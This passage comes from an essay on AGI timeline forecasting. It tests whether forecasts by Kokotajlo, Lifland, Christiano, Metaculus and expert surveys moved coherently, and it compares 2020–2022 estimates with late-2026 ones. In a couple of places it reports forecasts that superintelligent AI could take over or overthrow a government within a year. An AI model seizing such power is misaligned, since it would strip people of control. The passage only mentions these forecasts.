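### Movement and uncertainty

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised another test, which compares how much a forecast moves with how much its owner learns. To measure movement, square each change in the probability and add up the squares. To measure uncertainty, use p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If p₀ is the first forecast and p_T the last, a coherent forecaster satisfies

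E[sum of squared changes] = p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p_T(1 − p_T)].

Expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For a single step, this follows from the averaging rule. Because the average of p₁ is p₀, both quantities equal the average of p₁² less the square of p₀. In the example that starts at 20%, expected movement is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.015. Uncertainty starts at 0.16 and averages 0.145 afterwards, so its expected fall is also 0.015.

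Now suppose someone's yearly forecasts are 20%, 35%, 20%, 35% and 20%. Their movement is 0.09. A coherent forecaster who starts at 20% expects total movement of 0.16 by the time the answer is known. This forecaster has already made more than half of that movement and is exactly as uncertain as at the start, which suggests overreaction.

An excess only suggests this, though. Suppose another forecaster's probability rises from 20% to 25%, 30%, 35% and then 40%. Movement is only 0.01, but uncertainty rises by 0.08, so movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by 0.09, as before. Any net climb from below towards 50% produces an excess, even when the evidence fully justifies the climb. A coherent forecaster offsets this excess on other occasions, when their probabilities fall towards zero.

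The test therefore needs many separate questions. In the one-step example, the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty is either +0.06 or −0.09, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Detecting an average excess of 0.02 with reasonable confidence would take more than fifty independent questions like this one, which the arrival of AGI can't provide because it happens at most once.

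In one real example, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research moved his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15% and then back up to about 26%. Movement was 0.022, while uncertainty rose slightly. But under the bounds on falls and rises, a coherent forecaster can make these two changes up to 51% of the time, so they are no evidence of a mistake. Many such reversals would be evidence of one, because a coherent forecast can go from 20% to 30% and back at most 58% of the time, and ten times in a row less than half a percent of the time.

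### Trends that need no excuse

When nothing happens, the chance of AGI by a fixed date should usually drift down because less time remains, as in the 2021 calculation. A small chance of sudden good news balances the drift. The pattern to expect depends on what kind of news the forecaster is waiting for. If it is a single breakthrough, their estimate should drift down and occasionally jump up, whereas if it is a stall in progress, as in the earlier example, the estimate should drift up and occasionally drop.

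A forecaster can also move towards earlier dates several times because evidence of a single large surprise builds up over years. Say they give a 10% chance to AI being on a fast path. Each year brings a strong or weak result, and the chance of a strong one is 80% on the fast path and 40% on the slow path. After one, two, three and four strong years, the chance of the fast path is 18%, 31%, 47% and 64%. The forecaster is gradually finding out that they live in a world they had thought unlikely, though from outside they seem to keep failing to learn. Even after three strong years, they should give only a 59% chance to a fourth, and a weak year would lower their chance of the fast path from 47% to 23%.

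Something like this may have happened to careful forecasters since 2020. 80,000 Hours quotes Paul Christiano, who wrote in March 2026 that "we are now around the 90th percentile" of his timelines from 2021. He seems to mean that AI had moved faster than in about nine-tenths of the futures he considered in 2021. If a one-in-ten surprise is spread over five years, a forecaster who updates annually could easily move to an earlier AGI date every time.

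### Why median dates behave differently

Most published forecasts are medians, the dates by which forecasters give AGI an even chance of arriving. A median date isn't a probability, and it doesn't have to equal the average of the medians the forecaster might give later.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 45% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 55% chance of arriving in 2060. Their median is 2060. They expect news next year that has a 60% chance of raising the 45% to 55% and a 40% chance of cutting it to 30%. Their expected probability after the news is still 45%, so they are coherent. But their median has a 60% chance of moving thirty years earlier and no chance of moving later.

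Median forecasts can also move later without anyone making a mistake. If AGI has a known 5% chance of arriving each year, the median is always about thirteen and a half years away, so the median date moves back a year for every year that passes without AGI.

A better way to test a series of medians is to convert each median into a probability of the same claim, such as AGI by the end of 2030, and track how that probability changes. The conversion takes some guesswork when forecasters publish only the median.

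### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project publishes a history of its forecasts, so we can apply this to real people's forecasts. The dates below are median forecasts for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition requires more skill than Davidson's definition of AGI but sets no limit on cost.

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
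|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

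The earliest entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070 estimate is reconstructed from a 30% chance by 2040 that he had entered on Metaculus. His November 2020 estimate of 2030 was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI, so part of that twenty-year drop may come from a change in the question.

Lifland's series looks the least coherent, because every recorded move from 2021 to April 2025 was towards an earlier date. It looks much better if we track his probability for a fixed claim, that transformative AI arrives by 2036. He gave this a little over 10% in 2021 and about 20% in July 2022. By January 2026 his median was the start of 2035, which implies somewhat more than 50% by 2036. A coherent forecaster who starts at 10% reaches 50% at most one time in five, so this path is fairly unusual, but not alarmingly so. The milestones also differ slightly between forecasts.

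In July 2022 he moved his estimate to an earlier date because he had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, which is an ordinary kind of evidence. He has forgotten exactly why he moved it again before January 2024, but guesses that GPT-4 played a part. He has also forgotten why he moved it in mid-2024, but thinks it was at least partly because he was spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. That last move might have been reasonable deference or the overshooting that the commenter warned about.

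Other moves came from the group's own modelling. Lifland moved his estimate earlier when early versions of the *AI 2027* forecast gave earlier dates than he expected. In July 2025 he moved it later, after corrections to that model and a finding that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the old model at the end of the year, put full automation of coding about three to five years later, in large part because it estimated that AI would speed up research less before then. Little of this was new evidence about the world. Conservation of expected evidence describes someone who has already worked out everything their assumptions imply, which no real forecaster has done.

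The April 2026 update included both kinds of change. New models had kept METR's time horizons on the faster trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered from three years to one the 80%-reliability time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The doubling time can be measured, but the required horizon is a judgement that a forecaster in a different mood could have left unchanged.

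In August the group said its dates had barely changed and that it felt "somewhat more confident". METR published its report on Anthropic less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues now all think an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given an even chance that such an AI would arrive before 2029. They put the probability of AI that can do all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

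This brings Kokotajlo back to about where he was a year earlier. His median was 2027 in January 2025, so he gave the same sort of AI roughly a 50% chance of arriving before 2028. By January 2026 the chance must have been well below that. If it was 20% and is now back near 50%, his movement is 0.18, while a coherent forecaster starting at 50% expects 0.25 by the time the question is resolved. Under the bounds, a coherent forecaster could fall and return like this up to 25% of the time, so the pattern is suspicious but not conclusive.

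The size of the November move is easier to defend. The speed-up that the group now infers was very unlikely under its August model, and after a surprise that large, the averaging rule permits almost any change. The defence is weakest on how confident the group should be in the speed-up. Near the bottom of METR's range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2-fold, compared with the 1.7-fold that the group used. A coherent forecaster in November should therefore see a real chance that METR will revise its estimate downwards and the forecast dates will move later again.

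Many others moved their forecasts earlier at the same time. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain.

### Evidence or mood?

At the start of 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was July 2031. A year later it was November 2033, according to Wiblin. (Metaculus defines such a system by a list of tests, including assembling a model car, and sets no limit on cost.) A delay of more than two years can look like a sharp loss of confidence.

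The change is much smaller when expressed as a probability. If each forecast implied a constant yearly chance, the chance of general AI by July 2031 fell from 50% to 39%. A year passing without general AI would have lowered it to 44% anyway, so everything else that happened in 2025, including the disappointment over reasoning models, lowered it by about five percentage points.

A Metaculus median also summarizes many people's forecasts rather than one person's belief. Forecasters join, leave and forget to revise, so the median can take months to reflect news that each of them would take into account within a day, and this delay alone can produce a run of moves in one direction.

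However, moods about AI do swing. Wiblin offers technical reasons for the pessimism of late 2025 but says he isn't very confident in them. The public treated GPT-5 as a flop, although 80,000 Hours points out that it was exactly on the existing trend. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Two months later, after trying new ones, he compared them to a powerful alien tool. The new agents surprised most people, but the Epoch Capabilities Index had been climbing at its faster rate for over a year.

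Carlsmith describes the same thing happening to him. In April 2023 he read about 25 AI agents in a simulated town that organised a Valentine's Day party, and he felt himself take more seriously the idea that we live in a simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have been very confident that somebody would soon build such a town. Katja Grace, another AI forecaster, suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their numbers depend on which part they last thought about. A forecaster who commented on the AI Futures Project's April dates placed their own between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked and found them close to Lifland's. The forecaster admitted that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

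The best protection is to write down, before a result arrives, how each possible result would change the estimate. For example, a forecaster at 36% who is waiting for METR's next report on AI research might decide that a further speed-up would move them to 45% and a slowdown to 20%. Those numbers are consistent with 36% only if the forecaster gives the speed-up a 64% chance. If they actually think a speed-up is 90% likely, they should raise their estimate to 42.5% before the report comes out.

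## Do the AGI estimates of 2020 to 2022 now look too low?

Most estimates from 2020 to 2022 are well below informed estimates at the end of 2026. That doesn't show they were wrong, because AGI by 2036 is still an open question, and an estimate that now looks too low may have been reasonable given what people knew at the time. Davidson's 8% is a special case, because he deliberately left out AI progress and his method gives an even lower figure today.

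### The same questions, then and now

Davidson chose 2036 as his end date so that readers could compare his figure with an older guess. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy, put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10%. Davidson was forecasting AGI rather than transformative AI.

The next table compares estimates from 2020 to 2022 with later answers to the same questions. The dates are medians. The figures for Cotra, Metaculus and the 2022 forecasting tournament come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), and the survey figures come from Sarma and colleagues.

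| Estimate | Basis | What had to happen | Then | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | Outside view | AI does virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost | 8% by 2036 | 3–5% by the same method |
| Cotra, 2020 | Compute model | AI has an effect like the Industrial Revolution's | 2050 | 2040 (2022) |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Survey of AI researchers | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 | 2047 (2023) |
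| AI Impacts, 2022 | Survey of AI researchers | Machines fully automate labour | 2164 | 2116 (2023) |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | Public forecasts | One system passes a list of tests, including assembling a model car | 2040 | November 2033 (January 2026) |
| Superforecasters, October 2022 | Tournament | One system passes four easier tests | 2060 | No repeat |

Only Davidson's estimate is an outside view. Every time someone has repeated one of the other questions, the estimated date has moved earlier, by six to 48 years. The 48-year move may not mean much, because few respondents could have clearly pictured 2164. The survey figures are also old. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, call the 2023 survey the most recent large one, and its respondents had never seen a reasoning model.

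Davidson has published no known revision of his 8%. His later models use the inside view. His 2023 model gives 2030 after Crox's corrections. A toy model of his, which Lifland and colleagues drew on for their November forecast, gives superintelligence in about a year if there is a software-only singularity, meaning that AI improves AI software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips. Because that result depends on such a large assumption, it is not Davidson's current forecast, let alone a correction of his old one.

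It is hard to compare medians with an 8%, but several of the old forecasts contain enough detail to work out a rough chance for the end of 2036:

- The superforecasters gave their four tests a 5% chance of falling to AI by 2035, so a little over 5% by 2036.
- Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance that the compute for transformative AI would be attainable by 2030, and 46% by 2050. A straight line between the two gives 19% for 2036.
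- Metaculus's median of 2040 implies about 43%, if forecasters had in mind a constant chance each year. (The latest median implies 62%.)
- The forecasting group Samotsvety gave 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050 in January 2023, which works out at about 41%. Its target was an AI that could pass a demanding Turing test.

So not all the forecasts of that period were low. They ranged from about 5% to over 40%, for targets of varying difficulty, and Davidson's was near the bottom.

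### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Some forecasters now expect AGI or something beyond it next year, and others still expect to wait decades. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recorded a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil in November, and Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, writes that they agreed on much more than he had expected. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, gives Christiano's latest forecast. The heads of AI companies are also bullish. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI within two to three years, and Digg reported in November that his co-founder Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" a better than even chance of arriving before 2028.

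| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence could overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
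| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI is more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | AI is more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Toby Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Surveyed superforecasters | AI beats most professionals at nearly all non-physical work | Median 2047 |
| Surveyed experts | AI beats most professionals at nearly all non-physical work | Median 2050 |

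(The AI Futures Project and Christiano assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The two survey medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100.)

The most informative estimate in the table comes from Erdil, one of the sceptics. He gives AI that surpasses every expert a 20% chance of arriving within about two years, whereas Davidson gave AGI an 8% chance over sixteen years. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the gap between their probabilities isn't huge. Ord, who favours very wide distributions, still thinks transformative AI is likely a decade away (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, interview, July 2026).

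Others think the November forecasts went too far. Mowshowitz gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. The economics blogger Karthik Tadepalli endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic but later became less comfortable with the conclusions people were drawing from them. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI late mostly accept that AI research could speed up. They doubt that an automated researcher could quickly become good at everything else, since that may take data from other fields that nobody has collected. METR's report has no evidence on that point, so it shouldn't change their minds about it.

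### What surveyed experts believe

People who publish AGI forecasts often have something dramatic to say. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a better guide to informed opinion in general, because its members answer the same questions whether or not their views would attract an audience.

The definition of AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey is also fairly close to Davidson's. It requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that such an AI exists, which could add a few years to the forecasts.

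The headline median of 2050 assumes that this happens before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, they gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 50% by about 2057, though multiplying medians from two questions is only approximate. The overall chance by 2036 is perhaps 15%, roughly double Davidson's 8%. This is a much smaller change than the November forecasts suggest.

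AI may be progressing faster than the experts predicted. They expected it to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and superforecasters expected this by 2028. Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours at that reliability in the spring. If the 80% horizon also doubles every four months, the best models passed eight hours around October, although METR has not confirmed this with a measurement.

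The panel's opinions also change slowly. The experts forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Their average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, during which agents able to do a day's programming arrived. The medians also don't show how much the experts disagree. In the panel's first results, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Still, nearly all of the forecasts were far more conservative than the warnings from heads of AI companies.

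### Christiano's 90th percentile

80,000 Hours quotes Christiano as saying in March 2026 that the present was at around the 90th percentile of his AI timelines from both 2019 and 2021. He added that he no longer saw strong quantitative signs that transformative AI isn't coming soon, and that its arrival in one to four years would be consistent with existing trends.

If the percentile refers to how fast AI has moved, it can be checked against his 2021 forecast, which gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040. Assuming a constant chance each year, the fastest tenth of the futures he imagined would have transformative AI by about the end of 2028. That is in the middle of his new range of one to four years from March 2026. The new forecast is therefore quite consistent with the old one, since he now thinks he is living in one of the fast futures he already considered possible.

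When someone gives an outcome a 10% chance and it happens, that doesn't refute their forecast, because anyone who makes ten independent forecasts like that should expect about one of the outcomes to happen. But Christiano clearly no longer believes 25% by 2040, since by November he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.

Christiano's remark about quantitative signs is weaker evidence than it may sound. Forecasters have lost one of their best indicators, partly because METR's tasks are too short to measure the newest models. Christiano described this as "flying blind". Losing the indicator removes a reason to think AGI is far away, but it isn't evidence that AGI is close.

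### Is this a fair comparison?

Differences in definition distort the comparison more than anything else. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines. That can hardly account for a 69-year gap, because employers would have strong reasons to use machines that were better than people at everything. Even under the same definition, the wording of a question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the whole shift from 2060 to 2047. That shift is still informative because it compares answers to the same question, but a ten-year gap between two different surveys is weak evidence of a real difference in opinion.

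The 2022 tournament shows the problem within a single group. Superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and 75% by 2100, which suggests about 42% by 2070. Shortly afterwards, organisers asked them directly about AGI by 2070, defining this as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median answer was 13%, even though ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, which ought to have raised it.

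In October 2022, Metaculus had two AGI questions, and the median forecast was 2028 for the one with easier tests and 2040 for the other. Sarma and colleagues write that Metaculus's forecasts for both kinds of AGI have gone from 50 years away to five. That overstates the change for the harder question, whose median was still nearly eight years away at the start of 2026. Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced in September that AGI had arrived, and by his looser standard even the 2028 median would have been too late.

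The recent forecasts also rely on overlapping evidence, because the people behind them follow the same model releases and read one another's work. This weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that the case for earlier dates is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved in the same direction independently. The overlap was especially clear in November, when Lifland and colleagues named METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest single reason for their change, and many other people revised their dates in response to it. Mowshowitz suspects that many of them were catching up on changes they should have made months earlier. Either way, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

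Company leaders have an interest in predicting early dates, because they sell AI and need investors to pay for data centres. But Todd found that they were only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months, and that what they promised within six months typically took six to 18. According to Sarma and colleagues, the more bullish leaders expect AGI within one to four years. If delays are proportionally the same, that becomes one to 12 years. However, leaders predicting the next six months can often see the product already working in the lab, which isn't true of AGI.

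Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke to Patel as a private citizen. He also wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets, so his forecast doesn't look like marketing.

### Which estimates were too low?

Events haven't contradicted any of these estimates, and even the outcome in 2036 won't fully settle which were reasonable. If AGI has arrived by then, that will favor an estimate of 36% over one of 8% by a ratio of 4.5 to 1, while if it hasn't, 8% will be favored by 1.4 to 1. Events with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve, so the arrival of AGI wouldn't prove that 8% was an unreasonable estimate in 2021.

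The superforecasters' median of 2060 is the most likely to be too late. Their four tests were a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, questions from many fields of expertise, interview-level programming problems, and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. Today's best models can clearly handle the questions and the programming. A single system would have to pass all four tests, but the superforecasters' 5% chance of that by 2035 still seems low.

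Compared with what informed people believe now, the gaps vary a great deal:

- **Davidson's 8%** is about half of what surveyed experts seem to believe. It is less than a quarter of the 36% that the three-hypothesis calculation gave after taking AI progress into account, or about a sixth if the comparison uses odds. That makes it much too low as an overall forecast, which Davidson said it wasn't. It isn't too low as an outside view, since six more years without AGI have reduced it.
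- **Cotra's median of 2050** looks at least ten years too late. She moved it to 2040 herself within two years, well before anyone had measured how badly her model underestimated algorithmic progress. Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038, and his views are far from extreme.
- **AI researchers' median of 2060** looked 13 years too late by 2023, but the evidence since then is less clear. The 2026 panel's 2050 is no earlier than the 2047 that researchers gave three years before, even though its definition of AGI is easier to meet. The two groups contain different people, so this doesn't show that experts have stopped updating, only that no survey yet confirms a further move.
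- **The superforecasters' 13% by 2070** has aged worst. In 2026 superforecasters gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a median of 2047 if it happens, which comes to about 40% by 2047. That is three times the probability in less than half the time, for a broadly similar definition.

One way to judge an estimate without hindsight is to check whether the forecasters contradicted themselves. The superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that transformative AI, defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year, would arrive by 2070. But they gave only a 3% chance of that same growth by 2100, even though the chance can't be lower over a longer period. About 26% of them gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years. The AI researchers' estimate of 2164 for full automation is also hard to reconcile with their estimate of 2060 for machines that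 beat humans at everything. These numbers deserved little trust even when they were made.

An estimate can also be judged by whether the forecaster overlooked available evidence. Scaling laws and GPT-3 were public by the time Davidson published, and he openly excluded them. Forecasters who did use such evidence gave estimates that weren't much higher than his. In 2021, Lifland gave transformative AI a little over 10% by 2036, and Cotra's model implied about 19%, just above Davidson's range of 1% to 18%. Davidson's 8% was therefore cautious for 2021 but not unreasonable. Cotra's median was reasonable too, despite its weak input on algorithmic progress.

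The Metaculus and Samotsvety forecasts need the least revision, since they already gave AGI around a 40% chance of arriving by 2036. Their targets were easier to meet than Davidson's in some respects. The forecasts look good in hindsight, but no one can yet show that they were accurate. If no AI has passed their tests by 2036, their forecasts will have been further off than the superforecasters'.
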